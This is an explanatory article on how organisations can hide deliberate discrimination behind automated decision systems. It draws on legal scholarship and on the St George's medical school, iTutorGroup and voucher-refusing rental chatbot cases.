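# Using AI decision systems to hide deliberate discrimination behind a neutral-looking process

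## What it means to hide discrimination behind an automated decision

Organisations use software to decide, or help decide, who gets a job interview, a loan, a flat, a university place or a visit from a fraud investigator. Some of these programs apply rules written by people. Others derive a scoring rule from past records, and the newest are language models, which follow instructions in ordinary language and respond in text. Laws in many countries forbid basing these decisions on protected traits such as race, sex, age and religion. An organisation that wants to exclude a group anyway can build the exclusion into the software and then claim that the software made the decision. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014), an early article on data analysis and US discrimination law, calls this practice masking.

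Suppose a landlord with several hundred flats wants no tenants from one ethnic group. Refusing them for that reason is illegal, and a letting agent given that order might repeat it in court. So he buys screening software from another firm, the vendor, and becomes its operator, the organisation that uses the system and sets its instructions. The software receives applicants' previous addresses but not their ethnicity. He has the vendor weight the addresses heavily because most members of the group live in three districts of the city. An applicant from one of those districts gets a letter telling her that her score fell below the threshold.

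The landlord used her address as a proxy, an input that stands in for a protected trait. Because the proxy is a place, he also engaged in redlining, which means refusing a service to certain neighbourhoods, or offering them a worse one, because of who lives there. And he committed disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. European law calls this direct discrimination. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs does not excuse him. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) paraphrases the question that the US Supreme Court asked in a 1979 constitutional case: did the decision-maker choose the rule because of its harm to the group, or in spite of it? Disparate treatment does not require personal hostility. An employer who prefers men only because customers prefer them, or because accurate statistics show that women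 leave sooner, also commits it.

Suppose a second landlord buys the same product and keeps the vendor's default, which puts heavy weight on addresses, without ever thinking about who lives where. He turns away the same people. His rule looks neutral but harms one group more, and if he cannot adequately justify it, it counts as disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination. Legal scholars disagree about why the law should cover him at all. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two camps. One sees disparate impact as a way to catch bad motives that nobody can prove, because if a manager has no good neutral reason for a harmful rule, a bad reason becomes more likely. The other objects to any unjustified practice that keeps a subordinate group down, whatever the motive. On the first view, an applicant can bring a claim against the careless landlord largely because the law is meant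 to catch landlords who discriminate deliberately.

When the applicant complains, the first landlord says the software scored her. The vendor says it sold a tool and the customer chose the settings. The agent says she read out a number. All three statements are true, but nobody takes responsibility for the decision, which is known as an accountability gap. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency* (2019) compares such systems to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "machine" with a human player concealed inside. It argues that people control the design and use of the software, and that claims of trade secrecy hide their role.

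### Where an operator's choices enter

How much room the landlord has depends on how people build these systems. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a system that learns from records consists of two programs. A "trainer" uses past records to produce a scoring rule, and a "screener" applies the rule to each new person. They argue that the screener follows mechanically once someone has chosen which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer and how to train, including on which examples. Any discrimination in its scores therefore traces back to those choices, though public worry tends to focus on the screener as a black box that might do anything. Their analysis covers programs that predict an outcome from records. Someone must also choose a cut-off to turn a score into a yes or a no, and language models have since added choices about written instructions and fine-tuning.

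Before a computer can predict who will be a "good worker" or a "good tenant", someone has to choose a measurable outcome to stand for it. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a firm that employs people to enter data. It could measure output by the amount of data entered or by hours at work, and the hours measure may disadvantage women, whose duties at home differ on average from men's. An employer might choose hours in good faith, thinking that an idle computer wastes money, or might choose it in order to employ fewer women. An outsider would find the same plausible measure and the same business reason in either case. Kleinberg and colleagues think accidental discrimination happens most easily when the designers have the program predict a human judgement, such as a manager's rating, because it then reproduces any bias the manager had.

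A hiring program's training examples may come from an employer that for years rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges. Barocas and Selbst (2015) and *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* use this as the model case of a program that learns a prejudice from decisions its builders took as the truth. Gaps in the records do similar damage. A firm knows how people performed only if it hired them, so a manager who felt threatened by able women, and hired only those who interviewed badly, leaves behind records in which women look weak. The analyst who later uses those records may not know this. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a deliberate version, in which a firm sets out to create a poor track record for minority workers so that a later model will predict that they perform poorly. This is hard to see from outside because every record is accurate, and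 the distortion comes from who was included.

An employer can hide discrimination in the choice of input features. Evolv, a company that predicted staff turnover for employers, found that the distance between home and workplace was among its best predictors. It dropped the feature because it knew that segregated housing could make distance a proxy for race. Barocas and Selbst testified to a commission that other companies kept using it. A prejudiced employer could go further and search the data for a reliable proxy that nobody would recognise as one. To an outsider, that employer's list of features would look like an innocent one, because both contain everyday facts and leave out the protected trait.

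Leaving protected traits out of a system's inputs does much to make it look neutral. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development once proposed a rule that would have protected housing providers from disparate impact claims over their algorithms. *Locked Out by Big Data* (2020) describes the proposal as immunity for providers who rely on algorithms. According to Xiang (2022), the protection would have covered algorithms that used neither protected traits nor close substitutes for them, but the department removed the language from the final rule. Xiang adds that machine learning researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and widely regard it as naive, because removing the traits and their close substitutes does little to ensure an unbiased result.

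Kleinberg and colleagues simulated college admissions using records of US students who entered eighth grade in 1988 and later attended a four-year college. They admitted students by predicted college grades and held the share of admitted students with low grades at 14 per cent. A model that ignored race admitted a class that was 7 per cent black, while a model that used race admitted one that was 19 per cent black. High-school results predicted college success differently for black and white students, and only the model that used race could account for this. Whether a model uses a protected trait is therefore weak evidence of whether the intent behind it was good or bad. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that courts would still be very uncomfortable with the race-aware model.

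A score ranks people, but somebody still has to choose the cut-off, and that choice can hide discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues discuss a security firm whose head requires guards to run a mile and a half in twelve minutes, a rule that excludes more women than men. He says that a guard at that speed will catch the suspect in most chases. He may believe it, or he may have looked for a speed that few women reach, and a judge with no experience of guarding buildings would struggle to tell which. A cut-off on a software score raises the same difficulty, and it looks more respectable because the number came from a computer. An investigator would learn more from when the operator chose the cut-off, and whether it had already seen the scores by group, than from the number itself.

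Anyone who deploys a language model can give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the people being judged do not see. An innocent operator might ask for tenants with a steady rental history without noticing that recent immigrants seldom have one. Another operator might write the same instruction in order to exclude recent immigrants, or might explicitly name the unwanted group. In all of these cases the applicant receives a polite refusal, and any reasons in it are also generated by the model and need not mention the instruction.

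**Fine-tuning.** An operator or vendor can also train an existing model further on examples it chooses. A firm might use its past decisions so that the model follows house practice, and unknowingly pass on an old bias. Another might deliberately choose examples in which members of one group always get the unfavorable decision. In both cases the preference is stored in the model's millions or billions of numerical settings, not stated in words. Finding out how it got there requires the examples and the name of whoever chose them. Because vendors fine-tune models as well as operators, this further widens the accountability gap.

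### Purpose, tolerance and accident

A guilty choice and an innocent one can look alike from the outside at each of these points, but they differ in what the people who made them knew and wanted. In deliberate hiding, the operator wants to exclude the group and chooses a neutral-looking way to do it. In knowing tolerance, the operator learns that its system gives a group lower scores and, without having wanted this, carries on because changing the system would be expensive or make it less accurate. In an accident, nobody knew that the system was scoring the group lower.

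One feature, such as commuting distance, can fit any of these cases. A company that uses it without thinking about housing patterns discriminates by accident. If the company learns of the pattern and keeps the feature for accuracy, it tolerates the discrimination. A company that adopts the feature because of the pattern discriminates on purpose. Under the 1979 test, a company that tolerates the result acts "in spite of" it and so escapes a charge of disparate treatment, though it may still face a disparate impact claim. An operator that never breaks its results down by group can honestly say that it did not know, which gives careful lawyers a reason to advise against checking.

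Deliberate discrimination is harder to distinguish from tolerated discrimination when the protected trait is useful to the business. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) define proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately and is useful to a firm at least partly because of that harm. Firms historically did this on purpose, for instance by using postcodes. Prince and Schwarcz argue that it can also happen unintentionally, whenever group membership helps to predict something the firm legitimately wants to know. Suppose an employer uses a program to pick the salespeople who will sell most, and customers buy more readily from white staff. The program will favour white applicants, through proxies if it has no data on race. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this can be disparate treatment even though the program never received anyone's race, and that the hard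 part is establishing the facts.

Barocas, in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, divides critics' complaints about data analysis in a related way. Some fear conscious prejudice in disguise, some object to errors that fall on particular groups, and some object to accurate predictions that entrench existing inequality. His example of conscious prejudice comes from the conference organiser Alistair Croll, who imagined a company that guesses people's race from their taste in music and refuses them loans on that basis. Enforcement has long relied on keeping information about protected traits from decision-makers or forbidding its open use, and inferring those traits from other data gets around both. Barocas takes the threat seriously, but he attributes the prejudice in Croll's story to the company rather than to the data mining it uses as a tool.

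### Whether software conceals intent or exposes it

The two best-known accounts disagree about how much difference the tool makes. Barocas and Selbst gave theirs in July 2015 to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. They said that data mining could "breathe new life into traditional forms of intentional discrimination" and that fears of masking were technically well founded. But they thought unintentional discrimination was the more pressing concern, because it would be far more common and easier to overlook. They reasoned that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer has little to gain from a complex and costly disguise.

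Barocas and Selbst also explain why victims of well-hidden discrimination might have no other legal remedy. A US job applicant who cannot prove intent must rely on a disparate impact claim, which an employer can answer by showing that its practice predicts performance at work. Data mining finds just such predictive correlations. An employer who chose a proxy out of prejudice might therefore defeat both the intent claim and the disparate impact claim if the proxy also predicts something relevant.

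The argument that cost discourages masking, or hiding deliberate discrimination behind a neutral-looking process, is weaker than it was in 2015. Masking discrimination in a hiring rule then took data, statisticians and time. An operator of a language model can now do it by writing an instruction, which takes a minute, and a small landlord can afford this as easily as a bank can. This method doesn't necessarily hide the discrimination well, however, because someone may find the written instruction.

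Kleinberg and colleagues build on that last possibility, though for an earlier generation of software. They argue that discrimination is easier to prove when algorithms are involved, or at least can be made so. They start with the difficulty of proving discrimination by people. Managers lie about their motives, and psychological research suggests that they often do not know them. Bertrand and Mullainathan, two economists, sent employers in Boston and Chicago invented CVs that were identical apart from the name, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more calls for interview. Even this experiment cannot show that a particular employer rejected a particular person because of race, since nobody can rerun a manager's decision with only the name changed.

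An investigator can test software for hidden discrimination by submitting two applications that are identical except for one trait and seeing whether the result changes. If she has the training data, the inputs and the outcome the firm chose to predict, she can also repeat the training herself. A markedly better model than the firm's would suggest that someone had tampered with the original or had not tried very hard. She can run the training program on artificial data in which black applicants are more productive and check that the resulting model ranks them higher. She can also compare the hiring gap under the firm's chosen outcome with the gap under others it could have used.

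None of this directly reveals intent. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that motive can still be inferred, because a firm must commit itself to a stated outcome, which the rest of its conduct may contradict. If a firm says it trained its program on punctuality because it values punctuality most, but years of appraisals and promotions hardly mention it, the contradiction can serve as evidence of intent in place of a confession. This argument is persuasive for a large employer with extensive records. It has less force against the hypothetical landlord, who has no appraisals to contradict the stated reason and can truthfully say that some people from those districts have fallen behind with the rent.

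The same paper says the claim also depends on the law requiring operators to store every component, including training data, and hand it over for examination. It warns that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. It names two obstacles. Some systems, such as those that place online advertisements, change so fast that no one keeps a copy of any given version, and vendors who sell to public agencies resist disclosure to protect their product. A later restatement, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2020), concedes that algorithms as currently used can increase the risk of discrimination.

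Given that condition, the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Neither side thinks software is neutral or denies that people can misuse it. They disagree about what evidence an outsider can realistically obtain and whether it would settle anything. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, takes a middle position, arguing that masking poses no conceptual puzzle for the law but may be hard to prove in practice. *Big Data and Discrimination*, by Gillis and Spiess, examines credit pricing and finds that automated rules are more transparent, but so complex that existing legal tests are hard to apply to them. *The racist algorithm?* proposes requiring openness about inputs and results rather than code, since systematically discriminatory results are reason enough to distrust or redesign a system. That would help the victims of both landlords, but it would not show which landlord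 intended to discriminate, which matters wherever a legal claim requires proof of intent.

Documented cases provide evidence about these positions. They support Kleinberg and colleagues' view when investigators find in the code, data or instructions an intent that interviews and letters had not revealed, and support it more strongly if the operator kept those records routinely. They support the masking argument when a deliberate exclusion went unnoticed for years, when it surfaced only because an insider talked, or when investigators had the complete system and still could not tell why someone had chosen a feature. Barocas and Selbst's belief that most harm is unintended is harder to check, because a tally of court cases omits both the operators who successfully hid a motive and the careless operators whom nobody audited. A better test would be to audit a random sample of systems, using auditors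 with the power to see the records and question the people who made the choices.

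## The London medical school whose program marked down women and ethnic minorities (1979 to 1988)

An early, well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which used a computer program in the 1980s to choose which applicants to interview. The program marked applicants down for being women or from an ethnic minority. In February 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, found that the school had directly discriminated on racial grounds. A member of staff had written the program, so the school could not blame an outside vendor. The program was simple enough that one person exposed it in a few minutes, but by then it had been doing all the school's initial selection for about four years.

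### Copying the selection panel

St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those it interviewed, so it rejected most applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, a chemical pathologist on the staff, began writing a program in the 1970s to screen the applications, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) write in *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, that the school hoped the program would save staff time and remove inconsistencies in how staff handled the forms.

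Franglen analysed how the staff chose applicants, then wrote a scoring rule to imitate their choices. He adjusted it until, by 1979, its results closely matched the selection panel's gradings, with a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

Tuning the program to match the panel preserved whatever prejudice the panel had. If the panel graded a woman below an equally qualified man, a program that graded them equally would have matched the panel less well, and Franglen would have had reason to adjust it. Kleinberg and colleagues later warned that programs that predict a human judgement can preserve its bias in the same way. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and reflected what was already in the system.

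To copy the panel's treatment of ethnic minorities, the school had to deduce race from each applicant's surname and place of birth, because the national application form had no question about it. The imaginary landlord in the previous section used addresses to keep ethnicity out of his system, whereas St George's used surname and birthplace as proxies to add it.

The program inferred race crudely, from surname and birthplace. Aggrey Burke, a Jamaican psychiatrist at St George's who later helped to expose the program, had a surname that could easily pass as European, so only his birthplace would have identified him as non-white. A black applicant with the same surname and a London birthplace might have escaped the penalty.

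### What people inside the school knew

Burke and his colleague Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist, suspected London's medical schools of discrimination before they knew that the program existed. According to Camden New Journal's *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, they had noticed how few students from ethnic minorities the schools had, so they checked the names of students who took their final examinations at 11 London schools from 1982 to 1984. The share of non-European names ranged from 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School to 16 per cent at the Royal Free, and was 12 per cent at St George's. In 1986 they published their conclusion that there was racial and sexual discrimination in student selection. The figures gave good grounds for suspicion but could not show how any particular school had reached its decisions.

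Collier had meanwhile noticed a handwritten number on the application forms of the students he interviewed, and guessed that it was a score. According to *A Racist Episode*, a blog post he wrote more than thirty years later, he sent four letters to the dean, Richard West, and got one reply, which did not address his concern. He recalls that when they met in a corridor, the dean told him that he would not understand the computer program and that everything was under close review. The dean used the program's technical nature as a reason not to explain it, much as others used trade secrecy in later cases, although the explanation would have been short.

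William Evans, a junior administrator who worked with the program, had already complained to his line manager in 1984 that it discriminated. According to a confidential internal memo that Collier quotes, the manager told Evans to keep the matter confidential. The manager particularly did not want Collier to hear of it because of "his known interest in racial questions", and doubted that Collier would follow the right procedures. The school kept using the program for two more years.

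### One application, two scores

In November 1986 Collier walked past the open door of an office where Evans was entering applications. Evans invited him in, and Collier saw questions on the screen about an applicant's gender and ethnicity. He asked Evans to make the applicant male and Caucasian, and the program returned a score of 19. He then asked Evans to make the same applicant female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview the applicant with 19 and reject the one with 37.

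Collier had run what investigators call a paired test, changing only the applicant's sex and ethnicity, so the extra 18 points came from those changes. Because he changed both at once, the scores do not show how much each contributed, but Evans told him that the program penalised non-Caucasian applicants much more heavily than women. The test also covered only one application. The program harmed applicants near the cut-off, since a very strong candidate might have got an interview despite the penalty and a very weak one would have been rejected without it. Counting the applicants it harmed required the school's records.

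Franglen then happened to come into the room. Collier told him that the program was illegal and that the school must stop using it immediately. Franglen answered, "It used to be worse." Collier considered this enough confirmation. The remark suggests that Franglen knew about the penalties, but he might have meant an earlier version of the program or the human panel before it. The quotation also relies on Collier's memory, in an account he published after Franglen's death in 2004.

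The case supports both Barocas and Selbst's pessimism and Kleinberg and colleagues' optimism. The old panel had evidently treated applicants the same way the program did, but nobody could have tested the panel like this. Once its habits were in a program, a colleague could measure them at a keyboard. This required access to the program, which the school's applicants did not have. Collier got access through luck and a willing administrator, after the official route had failed.

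### The complaint and the Commission's findings

The next day Collier and Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality. They sent a copy to the Equal Opportunities Commission, which dealt with sex discrimination, and delivered another to the dean. The Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

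The Commission's upper figure of 60 people a year is 3 per cent of the applicants. If the school interviewed a quarter of applicants, it is also about one in 25 of those rejected on paper. A rejected woman would have had no reason to think her rejection unusual, since most men were rejected too. Over the four years in which the program did all the initial selection, the Commission's upper figure would come to about 240 people.

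The Commission could have served a non-discrimination notice, a formal order to stop, but decided against it. According to Lowry and Macpherson, the school cooperated fully, took steps to prevent a recurrence and tried to contact people who might have been harmed. It offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. That is few compared with the estimated up to 60 applicants affected each year, though by 1988 many of the others had presumably trained elsewhere or given up medicine.

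Much of the Commission's criticism fell on the staff. Many of those involved in selection did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. This seems harsh on Evans, who had told his manager, unless the Commission meant a report to someone outside. The Commission recommended that everyone who takes part in selection by computer should be responsible for finding out what the program contains, and that no one person should have sole charge of any stage. Both recommendations address an accountability gap within a single institution. Franglen wrote the program, a committee approved it, Evans typed in the details and lecturers interviewed the applicants who got through, and most of them could regard the discrimination as somebody else's responsibility.

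Lowry and Macpherson mention no penalty for anyone who had written, approved or kept quiet about the program. Collier recalls that colleagues ostracised him for reporting it and told him that he had disgraced the school and given up any chance of a professorship. Some said that poor-quality students from ethnic minorities would now overrun the school. Burke had predicted that colleagues would treat Collier as a traitor to the school's "white tribe" and be easier on Burke, who had never belonged to it. But a later Camden New Journal tribute, *‘Thank you, Dr Burke’, the health service’s first black psychiatrist*, says that the medical establishment ostracised both men. Collier eventually became a professor and received a public apology.

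These consequences matter because the case depended on insiders. Evans understood the program but had no authority, and his manager could silence him. Collier had enough standing to write to a regulator, and the regulator had legal power to investigate. Without any one of the three, the school might have kept using the program for years longer.

### How a good record hid the problem

A medical school's share of ethnic minority students reveals little about discrimination without its share of ethnic minority applicants, and nobody could work that out because the national form did not record race. St George's looked better on race than most of its neighbours. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, more than twice the share at Westminster, so anyone comparing the two would have looked for discrimination at Westminster first.

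A made-up example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose two schools each have 2,000 applicants and interview 500. The first has 400 ethnic minority applicants and interviews 60 of them, so they make up 12 per cent of its interviewees. The second has 100 and interviews 25, or 5 per cent of its interviewees. But the first school has interviewed 15 per cent of its minority applicants and 27.5 per cent of everyone else, while the second has interviewed a quarter of each group. A school that attracts many minority applicants can therefore discriminate heavily against them and still have one of the highest minority shares in the city.

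The timing makes the real figure of 12 per cent an even weaker defence. Students who sat their finals between 1982 and 1984 had mostly entered medical school by 1979, before the program took over the initial selection. People had largely chosen these students, so the figure gave little information about how the program was treating applicants in 1985.

Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* uses St George's as a counter-example to the idea that high numbers of black and Asian students prove that universities admit people fairly. Leaving racial origin off the national form did not prevent St George's from using it, but it did keep others from checking whether it had. The Commission's remedy was to add a question on racial origin to the form and monitor acceptances against applications. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minorities required identifying them.

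In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Applicants from ethnic minorities fared worse at 12 of the schools, although the gap had narrowed since 1986. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, as one would expect if selectors were reacting to the name on the form. St George's had given its computer the same clue.

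### Whether the school meant to discriminate

There is a case for calling the discrimination accidental. The program's stated aims were to save work and treat applicants consistently, and nobody seems to have shown that these weren't the real aims. Franglen designed it to copy the decisions of a panel that already discriminated, and a person who sets out to reproduce existing decisions may never ask whether they are fair. Many of his colleagues did not know what the program did.

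But someone had to decide that the program would take account of ethnicity. The form did not supply it, so the school had to work it out for each applicant, and the program asked for it on the screen. Even if Franglen took the size of the penalty straight from the panel's past gradings, he could have left ethnicity out and accepted a slightly poorer match with those gradings. According to Collier, a senior committee also reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and found nothing wrong.

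No legitimate purpose explains the penalty either. Lowry and Macpherson answer the argument that some overseas doctors speak poor English by pointing out that the program judged only people who had applied through the national form, all of whom would have had good English. They also mention the fear that family commitments would take women doctors away from work. Rejecting women for that reason would still have been disparate treatment.

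Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026) reproduces a proposal by Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois for sorting such cases. He distinguishes a discriminatory rule that someone deliberately wrote into the code from a pattern that a system learned from skewed past data, and from a design choice that nobody tested. He matches the written rule to disparate treatment and the learned pattern to disparate impact. St George's has features of both, since its rule came from past decisions but a person put it into the program. It seems closer to the written rule because the penalty depended on sex and ethnicity themselves, and the Commission's finding of direct discrimination is consistent with this.

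That finding does not establish that anyone adopted the program to exclude women and minorities, let alone to disguise their exclusion. The evidence suggests that Franglen automated a prejudice the school already had, and that he or the committee either did not recognize it as prejudice or did not mind. This falls short of masking as Barocas and Selbst define it. After Evans gave his warning in 1984, at least one manager knew that the program discriminated, and the school's continued use of it was at best knowing tolerance. The clearest evidence of deliberate concealment is the memo about keeping the news from Collier, which had nothing to do with how the program worked.

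## Age limits in a tutoring firm's software and a rental chatbot that refused voucher holders

The program at St George's lowered applicants' scores, so only those near the cut-off lost an interview because of it. In two later American cases, plaintiffs alleged that software turned away a whole group at the first contact. One case concerned older people applying to work as tutors, and the other tenants who paid part of their rent with government vouchers. The tutoring firm denied the allegations, the rental companies admitted nothing, and both cases settled before a court decided the facts. The evidence that the software refused these people is fairly strong, but the evidence about who wanted that result, and why, is much weaker.

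### A rejection that depended on a birth date

iTutorGroup was the brand name of three linked companies that sold online English lessons to students in China. They hired thousands of tutors a year in the United States to teach from home. In May 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued them under the federal law against age discrimination in employment. As the EEOC (2022) described its case, the companies had programmed their application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older automatically. The agency said that they had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants in the United States because of their age.

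The software immediately rejected one of those applicants, Wendy Pincus, when she gave her real date of birth, according to a report on the EEOC's complaint in the trade publication HR Dive. About a day later she applied again, changing only her birth date to a more recent one, and the company offered her an interview. She then complained to the EEOC.

Pincus had run a paired test, as Collier did at St George's. He needed a colleague to let him use the program, whereas she needed only the public application form. Her test was also cleaner, because she changed one fact and he changed two. A recruiter might judge the same application differently on another day, but the company rejected one of hers so quickly that a recruiter probably hadn't read it. One pair of applications could not show where the age limits were or how many other people they had excluded. To find that out, she needed an agency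 with legal power to investigate.

The rule the EEOC described was fixed and involved no machine learning. The software compared a birth date with a limit that somebody had set for each sex. Bloomberg Government's *EEOC Settles First-of-Its-Kind AI Bias in Hiring Lawsuit* (2023) nonetheless presented the case as the agency's first over AI discrimination in hiring. The EEOC had encouraged that reading by linking the lawsuit to its new initiative on artificial intelligence. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw pointed out that neither the complaint nor the proposed settlement expressly mentioned artificial intelligence or machine learning. Its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that rejecting people whose birth dates are already known requires neither technology.

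A rule this simple is hard to explain innocently, because somebody has to enter separate age limits for men and women into the program. If the allegation is true, this was disparate treatment, whatever the reason for it. The limits also discriminated by sex, since the software would have rejected a woman of 57 but not a man of the same age. The EEOC sued only over age, but the settlement forbids the companies to screen applicants by sex as well.

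### What iTutorGroup denied and what it agreed to

iTutorGroup denied all the allegations. It also argued that its tutors were independent contractors, whom the age discrimination law does not protect. According to the court record in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*, the two sides planned to gather evidence on the contractor question first, and to turn to the applicants whom the software had rejected only after that. They settled in August 2023, before the second phase began, so nobody had to explain in court who chose the ages or why. Had the company won on the contractor question, the EEOC could have lost the case even with the age limits in plain view.

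A judge approved the settlement in September 2023 as a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Consent Decree* (2023) required the companies to pay $365,000 to applicants allegedly rejected because of age in March and April 2020. Half of each payment counted as back pay and half as damages. An equal split among 200 people would be $1,825 each, but the EEOC controlled the distribution, and only applicants who supplied the necessary information could claim. The companies admitted no wrongdoing. The exact age limits are slightly uncertain because the decree describes them as over 55 and over 60, while the EEOC's announcements give 55 or older and 60 or older.

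By then the companies had stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so most of the other terms apply only if they start again. They would have to give the EEOC 70 days' notice, train everyone involved in hiring, invite the rejected applicants to reapply and interview those who did. The decree lasts until at least September 2028.

The companies must also stop asking for a date of birth before offering a job, although they may ask whether an applicant is over 18. This removes the input that the alleged rule depended on, but it would not by itself prevent age discrimination, because an employer could estimate an applicant's age from the year they left university. The decree covers this by separately prohibiting any screening based on age.

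Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC when it sued, said, "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible." Responsibility was unusually easy to assign here because the EEOC alleged that the companies had programmed the software themselves, which left no outside vendor to blame.

### An automated leasing assistant that refused vouchers

The second case did involve a vendor. The federal Housing Choice Voucher scheme, often called Section 8, pays part of the rent for people on low incomes in private-market homes. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a voucher, wanted to rent a flat in a complex run by Harbor Group Management in Wheeling, a suburb of Chicago. An automated leasing assistant on the company's website told her it would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a local non-profit that works against housing discrimination.

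Open Communities investigated for more than six months, and in September 2023 it and Richardson sued Harbor, several associated companies and PERQ, the firm that supplied the assistant. Carey (2023), in *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination*, quotes their claim that the defendants "intentionally employed" PERQ's system to communicate a blanket policy against vouchers. Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) describes the assistant as "preprogrammed" to detect voucher holders and announce the ban. On that account, the refusal was a stock answer that depended little on the software's conversational ability.

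Fair housing groups have long run paired tests on landlords, with testers posing as renters. Fox 32 Chicago's *Watchdog group targets Section 8 discrimination in Chicago area* reported that testers in one investigation kept screenshots of messages in which estate agents or landlords changed their answers once the supposed renter mentioned a voucher. An automated assistant makes this testing easier. The law firm Spencer Fane warned landlords in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026) that a tester can start a conversation at any hour from anywhere, repeat it as often as necessary and keep a transcript.

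Open Communities (2024) said it had investigated automated voucher refusals at over 100 properties managed by the defendants. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reported over 100 instances, which may be the same count. The same answer at so many properties looks like a policy, though a single refusal might have been a software error. The transcripts could not show whether Harbor had asked for that answer or PERQ had supplied it as a default. Finding out would have required the firms' contracts and emails, or testimony from their staff.

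### Why refusing vouchers can be race discrimination

Vouchers are not a protected trait under the federal Fair Housing Act, so the plaintiffs had to connect the refusals to race. Open Communities said that 78 per cent of voucher holders in Illinois and 85 per cent in the Chicago area are African American, far above African Americans' share of the population.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about flats, of whom 150 are Black and 50 have vouchers. If 78 per cent of the voucher holders are Black, a landlord who refuses all vouchers turns away 39 of the 150 Black enquirers (26 per cent) and 11 of the other 850 (1.3 per cent). He is about 20 times as likely to refuse a Black enquirer as any other enquirer, although he has never asked anyone's race. He still accepts most Black enquirers, so his list of tenants might look racially mixed.

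This means a landlord could use voucher refusal as a proxy for race, but a landlord might also refuse vouchers simply because he dislikes dealing with the government. The National Fair Housing Alliance, whose work Open Communities cited in support of its lawsuit, has warned that refusing tenants over their source of income may camouflage race discrimination. Here, though, the alleged intent was to refuse vouchers. Carey notes that the practice did not explicitly target Black applicants, and Open Communities' public argument rested on the racial effect, which is a disparate impact argument. Nobody produced public evidence that Harbor or PERQ wanted fewer Black tenants.

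Illinois law avoids much of this difficulty because it forbids landlords from discriminating based on a tenant's source of income. A tenant there can challenge the refusal itself without proving anything about race. The protection is still in dispute. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul, Department of Human Rights Urge Illinois Appellate Court* (2026) describes how the state's lawyers asked the court to reject a landlord's attempt to narrow the ban.

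### What Harbor and PERQ agreed to

The federal judge signed a consent decree on 23 January 2024, according to the court listing in Law360's *Harbor Group International*. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes its main terms. Harbor agreed not to deny housing to voucher applicants "based solely on their source of income". For two years it would report to Open Communities its voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with an assistant that broke the Fair Housing Act by automatically refusing voucher holders. The defendants admitted nothing and said they settled only to avoid the cost of further litigation. The parties kept any payment confidential.

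The reporting duty is probably the most useful of these terms. Harbor could have corrected the assistant's wording and left its staff to refuse the same people later, and the word "solely" leaves room for a landlord to give a second reason for a refusal. A record of applications and denials would reveal either practice. PERQ's promise matters because it covers landlords who were never part of the lawsuit. The settlement left open whether a vendor is liable for such refusals, and the continuing lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* raises the same question about hiring software.

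### Why crude rules come to light

No case made public in 2025 or 2026 appears to have shown that an operator instructed a hiring or rental assistant to exclude a protected group. The closest development in housing is 114 complaints against Greystar, a large manager of rented flats. Han (2026) reports in *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints* that they followed tests in six states and Washington, D.C. They concern refusals of vouchers, whether by a person or a program. In hiring, Seyfarth Shaw reports that the EEOC now gives priority to charges of intentional discrimination that mention technology, while employers need not expect it to pursue disparate impact claims about technology. An employer that types in an age limit therefore faces a greater risk of action by the agency than one whose model disadvantages older people through ordinary-looking inputs.

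Blunt rules are also much easier for an outsider to detect. Under the rule alleged against iTutorGroup, changing the birth date would change the result for every otherwise acceptable applicant over the limit. Suppose a subtler program lowers older applicants' scores just enough to change the result for 6 in 100. An older applicant who reapplied with a later birth date would have a 94 per cent chance of getting the same answer twice. A tester who tried eleven different pairs of applications would still have about an even chance of seeing no difference.

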